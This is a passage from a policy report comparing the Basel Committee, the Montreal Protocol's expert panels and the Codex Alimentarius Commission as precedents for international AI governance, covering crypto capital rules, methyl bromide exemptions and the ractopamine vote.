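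The proposal set no date for banks to comply. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, expected this to make it hard for banks' risk teams to get funding for the work. Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that the central bank should finalize the rules that month.

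Whether this counts as acceptance depends on how acceptance is judged. The American plan is stricter than Basel III in one respect, because it would end the use of models for credit risk, which the Committee only limited. But it would also reduce capital overall, and it comes nine years after the 2017 agreement. The delay has probably done less harm than it might have, because large American banks already have to meet the minimum under both the model-based and the standard calculations, so they cannot use a model to get below the standard result.

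The delay affected other countries. Britain postponed its version to January 2027, and the EU moved its new rules on trading risk to the same date. Both cited uncertainty about American plans, and neither wanted its banks to face stricter rules than their American competitors. No country had to object formally in Basel for the timetable to slip.

### The crypto-asset standard

The Committee has had more trouble with a standard for banks that hold crypto-assets, which it agreed on in December 2022. Digital versions of ordinary securities get roughly the same treatment as traditional assets, as do stablecoins (digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar) that pass certain tests. Bitcoin and most other crypto-assets can receive a risk weight of 1,250 percent. A bank with $100 in bitcoin would then have $1,250 in risk-weighted assets and need capital equal to 8 percent of that,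 or $100, so that it could lose the whole holding without touching depositors' money.

The standard also limits how much of these riskier assets a bank may hold. Members were supposed to apply it from 1 January 2026, a year later than the Committee first planned.

In 2025, banking and crypto associations asked for a pause, as Investment Executive's *Basel Committee to accelerate crypto review* reported. They objected in particular that stablecoins on permissionless blockchains, which anyone can join, were in the same class as the riskiest crypto-assets, according to Ledger Insights' *Basel Committee confirms expedited review of crypto rules*. In November 2025, six weeks before the standard was due to take effect, the Committee announced a faster review of parts of it. The United States and the United Kingdom did not put the standard into effect on the agreed date.

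The governors endorsed the review in March 2026. The Committee discussed it again in Indonesia on 28 and 29 September but announced no concrete changes (Teixeira Alves, 2026, *Comité de Basileia reforça vigilância sobre inteligência artificial e risco das criptomoedas*). Members that applied the standard on time have rules based on a version that the Committee may soon change.

The review was not necessarily a case of regulatory capture just because the industry had asked for it. Stablecoins had grown quickly since 2022, and the United States had passed a law to regulate them. Regulators could reasonably conclude that a rule written just after a series of crypto failures was too harsh on some stablecoins. It would be more worrying if the Committee also lowered the risk weight on bitcoin without evidence that it had become safer. The standard's fate does show that a Basel agreement has little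 effect if the largest financial centres decide not to apply it.

### Banks and AI developers compared

The Basel Committee could rely on regulators who already had power at home. Bank supervisors can inspect a bank's books, stop it from paying dividends and withdraw its licence, and many had these powers long before they began to coordinate. Few countries have an agency with comparable authority over AI developers. If governments formed a similar committee for AI, most members could not enforce its standards until their legislatures passed new laws, and legislatures may be less willing than supervisors to adopt rules that foreigners helped to write.

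International banks also need access to foreign markets. A bank that borrows and trades in dollars can hardly operate without access to New York's markets, so American regulators have influence over banks from almost anywhere. As with aviation, this pressure would be harder to reproduce for AI, especially for a model that a company uses only internally or builds for its own country's armed forces.

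The third difference is that a bank's losses are mostly in money. Regulators can estimate how much a bank might lose and require it to hold enough capital to cover the loss. Something similar could work for ordinary damage from AI, such as a faulty system that costs its users money. It would not work for an engineered epidemic, because no reserve could undo the deaths, and the company would probably be bankrupt long before it compensated the survivors. Rules for harms of that kind have to prevent them.

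The danger of letting regulated firms measure their own risk applies to AI as well. Suppose a rule requires expensive safeguards for any model that scores above a threshold on a test of dangerous abilities. A developer that designs and runs the test has an incentive to understate the risk, as does a bank that estimates the default rates on its own loans. The developer can do so without lying, by choosing whichever of two reasonable tests gives its model the lower score, or by giving up the search for a dangerous ability after a few failed attempts.

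The bank studies suggest some remedies. Supervisors can ask several independent teams to assess the same model, much as Plosser and Santos compared banks' estimates for the same loan. They can also set minimum safeguards based on a measure the developer cannot easily misstate, such as the amount of computation used in training. These minimums would be crude, like the output floor, and would burden some harmless models.

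The Committee's treatment of operational risk may be the closest precedent for AI. Very large frauds and lawsuits are rare, so a bank has few past cases from which to estimate the risk, and different banks' models gave results that supervisors could not compare. The Committee replaced the models with a standard formula. An AI catastrophe would be rarer still, and a developer would have even less data from which to estimate its probability.

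## Assessment panels under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol's expert panels assess the evidence, and the treaty's 198 parties decide the binding rules. The protocol keeps the experts separate from the decision-makers, much as food regulators try to do, and nobody who currently represents a government may sit on the technology panel. At the Basel Committee, by contrast, the specialists who draft a standard often work for the officials who approve it.

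The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy ozone, as do several other chemicals. The parties have phased out 99.5 percent of these substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's small permanent staff.

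### What the three panels do

Article 6 requires the parties to reassess their controls at least every four years, after convening experts to report on the evidence. The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer* describes how the experts divide this work among three panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel, which involves hundreds of scientists, reports on the state of the ozone layer. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies what ozone loss does to people, crops and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) examines whether industry can replace a chemical, how soon and at what cost.

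The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) has 19 members and five committees, on foams, fire suppression, methyl bromide, medical and chemical uses, and refrigeration. More than 150 volunteers serve on the committees. Governments nominate the panel's members, and the parties appoint them for renewable terms of up to four years. But members serve in a personal capacity and may not take instructions from governments or employers.

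Many of these experts come from industry, because companies hold much of the information the panel needs. To judge whether a factory can give up a refrigerant, the panel has to know how well the replacement cools, whether it is flammable and what new equipment costs. Companies do much of the testing and don't publish all the results. Atmospheric scientists, by contrast, can measure ozone without help from refrigerator makers.

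The terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) forbid it to recommend policy, but that rule is hard to follow. In July 2026 TEAP called for governments to align their rules on PFAS, a large family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals, because broad bans could remove substitutes for ozone-depleting substances. *Summary of the 48th meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (Sollberger, Chasek and Laurens, 2026) reports that when the European Union questioned this, the panel answered that it was always "policy neutral". A call for aligned rules is close to a policy recommendation, but the panel could hardly predict the supply of substitutes while ignoring the laws that affect it.

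The parties also control much of what the panels study. At the same meeting, Lesotho proposed asking the panels for more information on nitrous oxide, an ozone-damaging gas that the protocol does not control. Nobody had yet suggested limiting the gas, but several Gulf states objected that farmers depend on activities that release it and that countries already had enough to do. Lesotho withdrew the proposal so that it could consult other African states.

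### How an adjustment binds every party

Once a chemical is on the protocol's list, the parties can tighten the limits on it by a procedure called adjustment. Paragraph 9 of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* sets out the steps:

1. A proposal must rest on the panels' assessments. The secretariat sends it to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. At the meeting, the parties must make "every effort" to reach consensus.
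3. If they fail, they may vote as a last resort. Adoption takes two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones.
4. The United Nations, which keeps the treaty's official records, notifies the parties. The adjustment takes effect six months later, unless the decision sets another date.

Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol bind every party without ratification, including those that voted against them. ICAO's members can notify ICAO of a difference and follow their own rule, but a party to the Protocol can lawfully avoid an adjustment only by leaving the treaty.

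The double majority makes it hard to outvote a whole group of countries. Suppose 150 developing and 48 developed countries vote. If every developing country and half of the developed ones are in favour, the proposal has 174 of 198 votes but still fails, because 24 is not a majority of 48. The 1987 text had required the winning side to represent at least half of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals, which gave the largest users a veto. The parties agreed to replace this rule in London in 1990, when they needed developing countries to join.

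Adjustments can also change the ratings of how much damage each chemical does. Under the protocol, each country multiplies its tonnage of a chemical by the rating before comparing the result with its limit. If the rating is 0.6, then 1,000 tonnes count as 600. If the parties raised the rating to 0.7, the same production would count as 700, and a country at its limit would have to cut production even though the limit had not changed.

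### Amendments and the Kigali example

Adding a new chemical to the protocol takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment at their 1992 meeting in Copenhagen. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), the adjustments bound every party from 22 September 1993. The amendment, which added methyl bromide among other chemicals, needed 20 ratifications and took effect only in June 1994.

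The parties adopted the most recent amendment in Kigali in 2016, adding hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the protocol. Industry had adopted HFCs to replace chemicals that harm the ozone layer. HFCs do not harm it, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment entered into force in 2019. By November 2026, 176 parties had ratified it and 22 had not, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Nearly every party has ratified the earlier amendments.

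A state can therefore stay outside the HFC limits for years while remaining in the treaty. The amendment still seems to be working. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. States also need to ratify only once for each group of chemicals. Now that HFCs are on the list, the parties can tighten the limits by adjustment for the states that have ratified.

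The distinction lets governments keep control over what the treaty covers while giving up some control over how strict it is. That seems reasonable in a field where the evidence changes faster than the list of problems. It would be less useful for a technology whose main dangers kept changing, because each new danger would need another ratification.

### Methyl bromide and the American exemptions

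Farmers put methyl bromide, a gas, into soil to kill pests before planting, and mills and warehouses use it for fumigation. In 1997 the parties agreed that developed countries would phase it out by 1 January 2005 and developing countries by 2015. They also allowed exemptions for uses they agreed were critical.

A government that wants an exemption for methyl bromide submits a request for each use. The Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, one of five such committees under the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), checks the requests against criteria from 1997 and recommends an amount to the parties, who then decide. TEAP had advised the parties to refuse exemptions where workable alternatives were registered, available locally and already in commercial use by similar businesses.

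The parties could not agree on the first exemptions at their regular meeting in November 2003, so they held the protocol's first extraordinary meeting in Montreal the following March. The United States submitted a draft decision, the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex III*, with an amount for each of the eleven countries that wanted exemptions for 2005. It entered its own request for itself and the committee's recommendations for the other ten. The last column below gives the uses the parties approved, from the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II*.

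| Country | Amount in the American draft (tonnes) | Who chose that amount | Use approved for 2005 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9,446 | US government | 8,942 |
| Italy | 2,134 | Expert committee | 2,133 |
| Spain | 1,059 | Expert committee | 1,059 |
| Eight other countries | 1,304 | Expert committee | 1,302 |

For each of the ten other countries, the parties approved an amount within about a tonne of the experts' figure, but they negotiated the American figure. Neither annex gives the committee's recommendation for the United States, so the two documents don't show how much of the American exemption the experts supported.

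The compromise set separate limits on use and production, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–26 March 2004* (2004). American farmers and businesses could use 8,942 tonnes, but the country could produce or import only 7,659 tonnes and had to take the rest from stocks. The American draft had contained the same production limit, so it was not a concession. It was also 30 percent of the 1991 level, the limit that had applied since 2003, so American production did not have to fall in the first year of the ban.

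The United States asked for exemptions for 2005, 2006 and 2007 in one decision, but the parties approved them only for 2005. They also left out some American uses, such as tobacco seedbeds.

In November 2004, however, the parties added about 2,600 tonnes to the 2005 exemptions. This brought the total for all countries to 16,050 tonnes, including about 9,500 for the United States, according to PAN North America, a group that campaigns against pesticides. The United States thus recovered roughly the amount it had requested in March. For 2006 it received 8,075 tonnes, about a tenth less than it had sought in its draft.

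The U.S. government also put pressure on the experts. In one request, the government wrote that it was "vitally important" for the committee to treat critical uses differently from the "essential uses" for which the parties had exempted other chemicals. When the parties sent part of the 2006 request back to the committee, the government supplied more data and asked it to reconsider. Governments are entitled to argue their case, and new data can justify changing a recommendation, but a country with a large agriculture department can keep arguing longer than a committee of volunteers can.

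American officials had a serious argument for the exemptions, which was that the alternatives did not work well enough in some places, especially for strawberries and tomatoes. The government had spent $150 million on research into replacements. The United States had also been a very large user, so a large exemption does not prove favouritism.

Other evidence suggests that the exemption was too generous. American use had already fallen to 7,674 tonnes in 2002, according to government data cited by PAN North America, although that figure may leave out what farmers took from stocks. The European Union also used its exemptions much more sparingly. The parties had approved about 4,010 tonnes for its members, but the European Commission's *Commission Decision* allowed them only 2,777. That was 14 percent of the EU's 1991 consumption, compared with 35 percent for the American exemption approved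 in March.

The Commission cut the amount because it found that alternatives had spread since governments prepared their requests. The committee's recommendations for Europe were therefore too high by the time they took effect, even without American pressure. The protocol lets any party adopt stricter rules than it requires, so the EU did not need anyone's consent.

The legal default favoured the governments that wanted a smaller exemption. If the parties had agreed on nothing, developed countries would have had to stop producing methyl bromide in January 2005 except for uses outside the ban, such as quarantine. But ten other countries that wanted exemptions would have lost them too. They may also have feared that the United States would ignore the ban. Expert advice seems to have decided the outcome for countries that could not sustain such a fight, while the United States treated it as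 a starting point for bargaining.

The damage was limited in the long run. By 2026 the world had phased out about 62,000 of the roughly 63,800 tonnes of methyl bromide it consumed in 1991. But the amount in the atmosphere has stopped falling, because the phase-out has never covered the fumigation of traded goods against pests. The committee believes effective alternatives exist for these uses too.

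### Rules on conflicts of interest

The March 2004 meeting set up a working group to review the methyl bromide committee's procedures. The conflict-of-interest rules now in force for all of TEAP date from 2012. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8* defines a conflict as a current interest of a member, or of the member's partner or dependant, that a reasonable person would think does, or appears to, significantly impair the member's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage.

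Each year, members must disclose possible conflicts of interest and who pays for their participation. They must report any changes within 30 days. They may withhold commercial secrets, but they must declare that they are doing so and stay out of all discussions on related topics.

The parties said they wanted these rules to make the public trust the panel's reports without driving away experienced people. A strict ban on industry ties would have helped build trust but driven those people away, so a job at a chemical company does not automatically exclude anyone. The rules also state that a strong opinion is not a conflict of interest. The parties expect members with opposing views and affiliations to balance one another.

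If consultation fails, the panel can exclude an unwilling member from a topic only with the votes of three quarters of the other members, which is 14 of 18 at TEAP's present size. Dismissing a member altogether takes only a two-thirds majority, though the member can appeal to the parties. The three-quarters threshold protects experts whose findings annoy a competitor, but also those who have a real conflict of interest and whose colleagues want to avoid a quarrel.

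The conflict-of-interest rules are probably good at identifying an expert who owns shares in a company that sells a substitute for an ozone-depleting substance. They are less effective when a committee's members all trained in the same industry and share its assumptions about what is feasible. The panel's main protection against that is its mix of members, and it has asked governments to help it find more women, younger experts and people from underrepresented regions. Governments can also get around the experts' independence by negotiating the question the panel must answer.

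### Money, reorganization and a near-vote in 2026

The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries' extra costs of complying with the protocol, and TEAP estimates every three years how much money the fund needs. According to *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, a report by the environmental campaign group EIA, donor countries wanted to restrict the latest study to the costs of compliance, while recipients wanted a broader one.

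allAfrica reported that the panel's final estimate for 2027 to 2029 was between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, little more than half of the lower figure. Almost half of the $695 million was left over from earlier years.

The donors had good reasons to doubt the estimate. The panel had calculated costs from the maximum that countries were allowed to consume, which can exceed what they actually consume. It had also assumed that all the developing countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would soon ratify it, which it acknowledged in July was optimistic. Australia and the United States pointed out that the fund had received far more than countries needed in the previous period. But donors also save money when the estimate is low. The panel had given a range, and no technical argument leads to exactly $695 million, so the governments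 settled the amount by deciding what they were willing to pay.

At the same meeting, after years of discussion, the parties reorganized TEAP. They restructured its committee on medical and chemical uses, whose 40 members already worked in two groups. The committees on methyl bromide and foams will normally report only every two years, and some in-person technical meetings will become less frequent. In July, Sollberger and colleagues had thought the parties were unlikely to decide so soon. The changes are modest, but the panel was short of travel money and many of its experts have served for well over a decade.

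A dispute over an election to the Implementation Committee came closer to breaking with the protocol's traditions. The committee examines cases in which a country may have broken the rules and recommends a response to the parties. In November 2025 the parties could not fill all its seats because the Eastern European group could not agree on a candidate. Some of the group's members disputed whether Central Asian states belonged to it. By July 2026 the group had two candidates, Azerbaijan and Uzbekistan.

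The parties called another extraordinary meeting for 14 July in Bangkok. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), the treaty's executive secretary warned that the parties might have to vote, which would be the first time they had failed to reach consensus in the protocol's 40-year history.

Negotiations among delegates delayed the start of the meeting by about an hour. The group then nominated Azerbaijan, and Uzbekistan supported the choice for the sake of consensus. The parties elected the new members by acclamation, without a vote, and postponed the argument about the group's membership.

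The parties have therefore never used the double-majority vote in Article 2 either. The rule may still influence negotiations, since a government that holds out alone knows that the others could outvote it. But nobody knows whether a large country would obey an adjustment it had voted against, and the methyl bromide exemptions suggest that the other parties would prefer not to test this.

### Why AI lacks the protocol's advantages

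The protocol's success depended partly on substitutes. Chemical companies could sell replacements for the products that governments banned, so some had much to gain from a well-timed ban. Progress has been slower where replacements are poor. Aircraft still rely on halon 1301, an ozone-depleting gas that puts out fires in engines and cargo holds. TEAP's fire committee expects supplies to run out around 2035, but planes now in production will need the gas for at least 50 years. An AI company barred from training a more powerful model has no obvious replacement product to sell. Researchers could help by finding safer methods that work equally well, and a technology panel for AI might usefully track them.

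CFCs were made in chemical plants, most of them by relatively few companies, so governments could control the supply at factories and borders without inspecting every refrigerator. The most advanced AI chips also come from a few producers, which makes this part of the analogy better than the rest. However, controlling chips does little about models already in circulation.

The protocol also pays poorer members to comply and can restrict trade with any member that does not. In November 2025 the parties suspended North Korea's right to trade in one group of controlled chemicals, the first penalty of its kind. Similar payments could help poorer countries supervise AI, but the countries with the most advanced developers are rich or powerful, and a fund of a few hundred million dollars a year would not persuade them to comply.

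Scientists can measure ozone-depleting chemicals in the air without needing permission to enter a factory. Such measurements have shown that emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, are higher than countries' reports imply. In July 2026, Saudi Arabia and India stressed that new monitoring stations must be voluntary and must not be used for enforcement, and in November the parties could not agree on how to run them. But measurements from existing stations let the Scientific Assessment Panel judge whether the rules are working, even when industry's figures are wrong. Experts on AI would depend on companies for information at least as much as the Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel does, and they have no comparable way to check it from outside.

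## Food standards at the Codex Alimentarius Commission

The Codex Alimentarius Commission also keeps its scientific advisers apart from the governments that adopt its food standards. Any of its 189 members can leave the standards out of national law, but they have carried weight in trade disputes since 1995. Governments now fight hard over the limits these standards set, and in 2012 they decided one limit by 69 votes to 67.

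### From a safe dose to a legal limit

Scientists who do not represent governments do the first part of the work. For additives and veterinary drugs, they meet as the Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA). Codex's parent organizations, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), run this committee. Smythe (2024), in *Industrial meat in Canada*, notes that JECFA assesses substances at Codex's request. A similar group assesses pesticides.

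For a drug given to livestock, the experts estimate an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance* (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012) explains that the experts assume a body weight of 60 kg and combine the intake with data on how much meat people eat. They then recommend a maximum residue limit for each tissue.

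Suppose the acceptable daily intake of a drug is 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight, or 60 micrograms for a 60-kilogram person. The table combines an invented diet with the limits that Codex adopted in 2012 for ractopamine, a drug that keeps pigs lean.

| Tissue | Amount eaten in a day | Limit (micrograms per kg) | Drug consumed (micrograms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle | 300 g | 10 | 3.0 |
| Liver | 100 g | 40 | 4.0 |
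| Kidney | 50 g | 90 | 4.5 |
| Total | 450 g | | 11.5 |

This person stays far below 60 micrograms. Someone who ate 700 grams of kidney would exceed it, though few people eat that much. Real assessments also count the drug's breakdown products. The limit therefore depends on whose diet the experts assume as well as on toxicology, which became an issue when China objected to the ractopamine limits.

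Governments take over in specialized committees. The committee on veterinary drugs, founded in 1986, decides which drugs JECFA should assess and recommends limits to the full Commission. Each committee has a host member, which pays for its meetings and supplies the chair. The United States hosts the veterinary drug committee, and the chair in 2025 was an official of the US Food and Drug Administration, according to USDA's *U.S. Codex Program Officials* (2025).

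A standard passes through eight steps:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The Commission approves the new work |
| 2 | The secretariat arranges a draft; for drug residues, JECFA recommends the limits |
| 3 | Governments and observers comment |
| 4 | The committee discusses the draft and may change it |
| 5 | The Commission adopts it provisionally |
| 6 | Governments and observers comment again |
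| 7 | The committee discusses it again |
| 8 | The Commission adopts the final standard |

If nobody objects, a committee can recommend skipping the second round. The Commission normally decides by consensus, though its rules allow a majority vote. A disputed limit can therefore wait at Step 8 for years. Limits for bST, a hormone that makes cows produce more milk, reached that step in 1995 and were still there twenty years later.

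### What the trade agreement changed

The World Trade Organization (WTO) began work in January 1995. Its members accepted several agreements, including the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), which aims to stop governments from using food safety and animal or plant health as an excuse to keep out foreign products.

Under Article 3.1 of the WTO agreement, members "shall base" their national measures on any existing international standards, including those of Codex, unless the agreement provides otherwise. Under Article 3.2, a measure that goes further and conforms to the standard is deemed necessary to protect health and presumed lawful.

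Paragraph 3 lets a country be stricter if it has a scientific justification, or if it has chosen a higher level of protection in line with Article 5. Victor, in *Risk Management and the World Trading System*, summarizes Article 5 as four requirements. The country must obtain a risk assessment and base its measure on it. It must not discriminate by demanding very different levels of protection in comparable situations, and the measure must not restrict trade more than is needed to achieve the country's chosen level of protection. When the evidence is insufficient, a country may act provisionally while it seeks more evidence.

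A government that copies a Codex limit on a residue doesn't need its own scientists to defend the limit, but one that bans the residue has to be ready to produce a risk assessment.

### The beef hormones ruling

The European Union began to ban growth hormones in livestock in 1981 and extended the ban to imported meat in 1988. EU opposition also delayed Codex limits for these hormones for years. In 1995, a few months after the SPS Agreement took effect, the Codex Commission adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The United States and Canada then challenged the European ban at the WTO.

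In August 1997 a WTO panel ruled against the EU on three grounds. The ban did not rest on a risk assessment, it was inconsistent with how the EU treated similar risks, and it was not based on the Codex standards. The panel read "based on" to mean "conform to". The EU responded that the panel had made Codex standards mandatory, according to the University of Reading's food law news service.

The WTO's Appellate Body rejected that reading in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998). Article 3 uses the two phrases in different paragraphs, so they presumably mean different things. A country could, for example, base a rule on a Codex standard by adopting only some parts of it. The judges also thought it unlikely that governments had meant to make voluntary standards binding without saying so clearly. A government that departs from Codex loses the protection of paragraph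 2, but the complaining country still has to make an initial case against it.

The EU nevertheless lost, because the studies it relied on did not properly examine the risk from hormone residues in meat. The judges upheld the EU's right to choose a high level of protection but required evidence to support the ban.

The EU kept the ban anyway. The WTO authorized the United States and Canada to retaliate in 1999, and their sanctions stayed in place for years without changing European law. The two countries eventually lifted them in return for larger duty-free quotas for beef produced without hormones. A rich importer like the EU could therefore refuse to comply with the ruling and accept the economic consequences.

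Writing after the first three SPS disputes, Victor concluded that international standards had remarkably little effect on national policy, except in countries that did not yet have elaborate rules of their own. *Is Codex Alimentarius All Talk?*, a later study of national laws on additives and food supplements, found that Codex's influence was "neither automatic nor uniform". Nicaragua, for instance, allowed additives that Codex accepted. Pakistan reportedly had no law on additives but let in imports on the basis of Codex standards. Codex seems to matter most to governments that cannot afford their own assessments. These governments are also the least likely to risk a trade dispute.

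### Arguments over whether to assess a drug at all

Before 1995, a country that disliked a proposed limit could let it pass and ignore it. After that, the limit could be used as evidence against the country in a trade case, so countries had a reason to block limits they opposed. Exporting countries also had a reason to press for limits on every drug their farmers used. Smythe, who observed many Codex meetings, reports that the link to trade law made a slow process even slower.

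The disputes soon extended to the first stage of the work, deciding which substances the experts should assess. In 2012 the United States wanted JECFA to assess zilpaterol, a drug that makes cattle put on muscle. The EU objected, and its delegate said openly that the reasons were not scientific and concerned European law, consumers' preferences and trade. Other opponents argued that an assessment would waste the experts' time, since governments would never agree on a limit.

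The United States replied that nobody should judge a substance before the experts had examined it. FAO's legal counsel pointed out that Codex had always put drugs on the list when they met the criteria, and the Commission did so again. The EU was right that members could not reach consensus, but if governments could veto an assessment, they would also decide which scientific findings other governments could read.

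Governments also do not always want for themselves what they support at Codex. Canada backed limits for bST in milk while banning the hormone at home because of its effects on cows. This is defensible, since a residue limit concerns only the milk. An exporting country also benefits from keeping the principle that only the safety of the food should count.

### The vote on ractopamine

Farmers mix the drug ractopamine into feed during the last weeks before slaughter so that the animals put on muscle instead of fat. Because the animals receive it so late, a little of it remains in the meat. American regulators approved it for pigs in 1999. The EU, China and Taiwan did not allow it.

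JECFA assessed ractopamine in 2004, 2006 and 2010 and recommended limits each time. The opponents would not agree to adopt them. At the Commission's meeting in July 2011, supporters tried to force a decision. Members first voted 64 to 54, with six abstentions, to vote in secret. They then voted 68 to 59, with nine abstentions, against holding a vote on the limits.

The Commission tried again in Rome a year later. USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), written by the American delegation, says that Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for it to be secret. Members voted 92 to 41 for a secret ballot and 68 to 64 to hold a vote on the limits, then adopted the limits by 69 to 67. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012) adds that seven members abstained.

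If one supporter had changed sides, the vote would have been a tie. Nine more members had favoured a vote than in 2011. Both ballots were secret, so outsiders cannot tell which governments changed their minds or why, and citizens could not check how their own delegates had voted. Secrecy may have protected small countries from pressure by large trading partners, which is a fair reason for it, but it also let governments avoid explaining their votes.

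Alemanno and Capodieci asked whether a standard that passed so narrowly should carry as much weight as one that everyone accepted. Legally, it probably does. In a 2002 case about sardines, the WTO's Appellate Body held that an international standard can count even if it was not adopted by consensus. The case concerned a different WTO agreement, but Alemanno and Capodieci saw good reasons to apply the ruling to food safety too.

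### Whether science had settled the question

After Codex failed to adopt the limits in 2011, the American trade office and agriculture department complained in a statement (USTR 2011) that Codex's own scientists had confirmed the drug's safety three times. They accused opponents of blocking the limits over questions outside Codex's mandate, and argued that poorer countries without their own scientists depended on Codex's standards.

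Costa Rica, Brazil and other exporters made a similar case in a WTO committee that summer (University of Reading, 2011). They said that 26 countries had allowed the drug for years without harmful effects, and that trade rules relying on Codex would become arbitrary if Codex could reject a limit despite the evidence.

The EU and China, which by the EU's count produced and consumed 70 percent of the world's pork, disputed the evidence as well as the principle. The European Food Safety Authority had criticized JECFA's analysis in 2009, partly because an important study of the drug's effects on the heart had only six volunteers. China said its own studies had found risks in parts of the pig that Chinese people eat. This objection had some substance, because JECFA had not finished work on a limit for lungs.

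The opponents also relied on a Codex statement from 2001, which allows members to consider "other legitimate factors" relevant to consumers' health and fair trade. Some delegates thought this covered public distrust of the drug, or the stress and aggression it can cause in pigs. Others saw these concerns as disguised protectionism. When other governments asked the EU in 2011 which factors it meant, it answered only that Codex should discuss them.

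The supporters had the stronger argument about Codex's mandate. The 2001 statement does not mention animal welfare, and a country that invokes other factors should be able to name them. The supporters were probably also right about the safety of residues in muscle, though they overstated what the experts had done when they called the matter closed. But JECFA was asked how much residue is safe to eat, and under the SPS Agreement its answer may also make it hard for a country that objects to the treatment of the animals to keep the meat out. Toxicology cannot justify that consequence, and governments could reasonably dispute it while accepting the experts' number.

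Both sides had money at stake. The United States exported large amounts of pork and beef, and an American company made ractopamine. European farmers, who could not use the drug, would have had to compete with cheaper meat from farmers who could.

### What the losing countries did next

The EU, China and Russia kept their bans. Alemanno and Capodieci had predicted an endless transatlantic trade dispute and thought the WTO would probably rule against countries with bans, but no government brought a case. Exporters had learned from the hormone dispute that they could win a case and still not be able to sell their meat.

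Instead, the exporters adapted. Canada set up a programme to certify pork as free of ractopamine, with checks on feed mills, farms and slaughterhouses. Most pig farmers in western Canada stopped using the drug, although their government had fought for the limits. Brazil later banned it to protect its exports. The Meat Institute, an American industry association, says that American pork bound for China comes from similar programmes.

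In a trade agreement with the United States, China promised to do its own risk assessment of ractopamine in pork. More than five years later, the American pork producers' association NPPC (2025) complained that China had not done the assessment and still banned ractopamine.

Taiwan, which belongs to the WTO but not to Codex, had less bargaining power. It adopted the Codex limit for beef muscle in 2012 under American pressure but kept its ban on pork with ractopamine, as the Taipei Times (2018) reported. In 2020 it set limits that allowed such pork, but the public objected and shoppers did not want it. American pork shipments fell by more than half, according to Food Business MEA's *U.S. pork industry faces Ractopamine challenge in Taiwan*.

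In February 2026 Taiwan signed a trade agreement with the United States that requires it to follow the Codex limits for ractopamine in pork, including liver and kidney, according to Pork Business' *A Trade Win for Beef and Pork*. The agreement still had to go to Taiwan's legislature, and Focus Taiwan reported that by March opposition politicians doubted it was still valid. The threat of American tariffs probably did more to change Taiwan's position than the vote in Rome, but Codex gave the United States specific limits to request.

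Zilpaterol followed much the same course. JECFA found no evidence that residues within its recommended limits would harm consumers. In 2022 the Commission voted to adopt the limits at Step 5 but refused to let them skip to Step 8. It adopted them in November 2023 after two more votes, against firm opposition from the EU, China, Thailand and Norway, according to Leprêtre (2024). Tyson Foods, an American meat company, had stopped buying cattle that had received zilpaterol in 2013, because of reports that some had trouble walking.

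### Company representatives at the meetings

Industry representatives can attend Codex meetings as observers or as members of a national delegation. The American delegation in 2012 had three leaders, 13 advisers from government and eight from outside it. The outside advisers made up a third of the delegation, but not necessarily all of them came from industry, because such advisers can also be academics or consumer advocates.

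Smythe reports that HealthforAnimals, an association of companies that make veterinary drugs, had 19 representatives as observers at the veterinary drug committee's meeting in 2021. The makers of ractopamine and zilpaterol were both on the association's board. Smythe also reports that American and Canadian delegations have included cattle farmers' associations, and that American delegations have also included drug companies. Consumer groups can usually afford to attend far fewer meetings.

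These numbers show that companies had plenty of opportunity to talk to the people who negotiated the limits. A seat in the delegation is especially useful because its members can influence a government's position before the meeting starts. The numbers can't be compared to tell whether industry's presence has grown, since one counts advisers to a single government at the Commission and the other counts an association's observers at a committee.

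It is harder to say whether the companies captured Codex. The Commission adopted the ractopamine limits that JECFA had recommended, so there is no sign that lobbyists loosened them there. The drug makers' side also took several years to win, did so by only two votes, and never got limits for bST, which suggests that the industry did not control the organization.

Companies may have more influence earlier in the process. They can urge governments to nominate their drugs for assessment, and they supply many of the studies that JECFA reviews. They might also gain influence by funding the expert committees. In 2012 the United States and the EU, which disagreed on most questions about growth drugs, wrote a joint paper on the committees' shortage of funds and raised the possibility of accepting money from outside government. They recognized that this money would have to meet FAO and WHO rules on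 independence. Even so, experts who depended on the food industry for their budget would find it much harder to persuade a sceptical government that a drug was safe.

### The Commission and its main members in 2026

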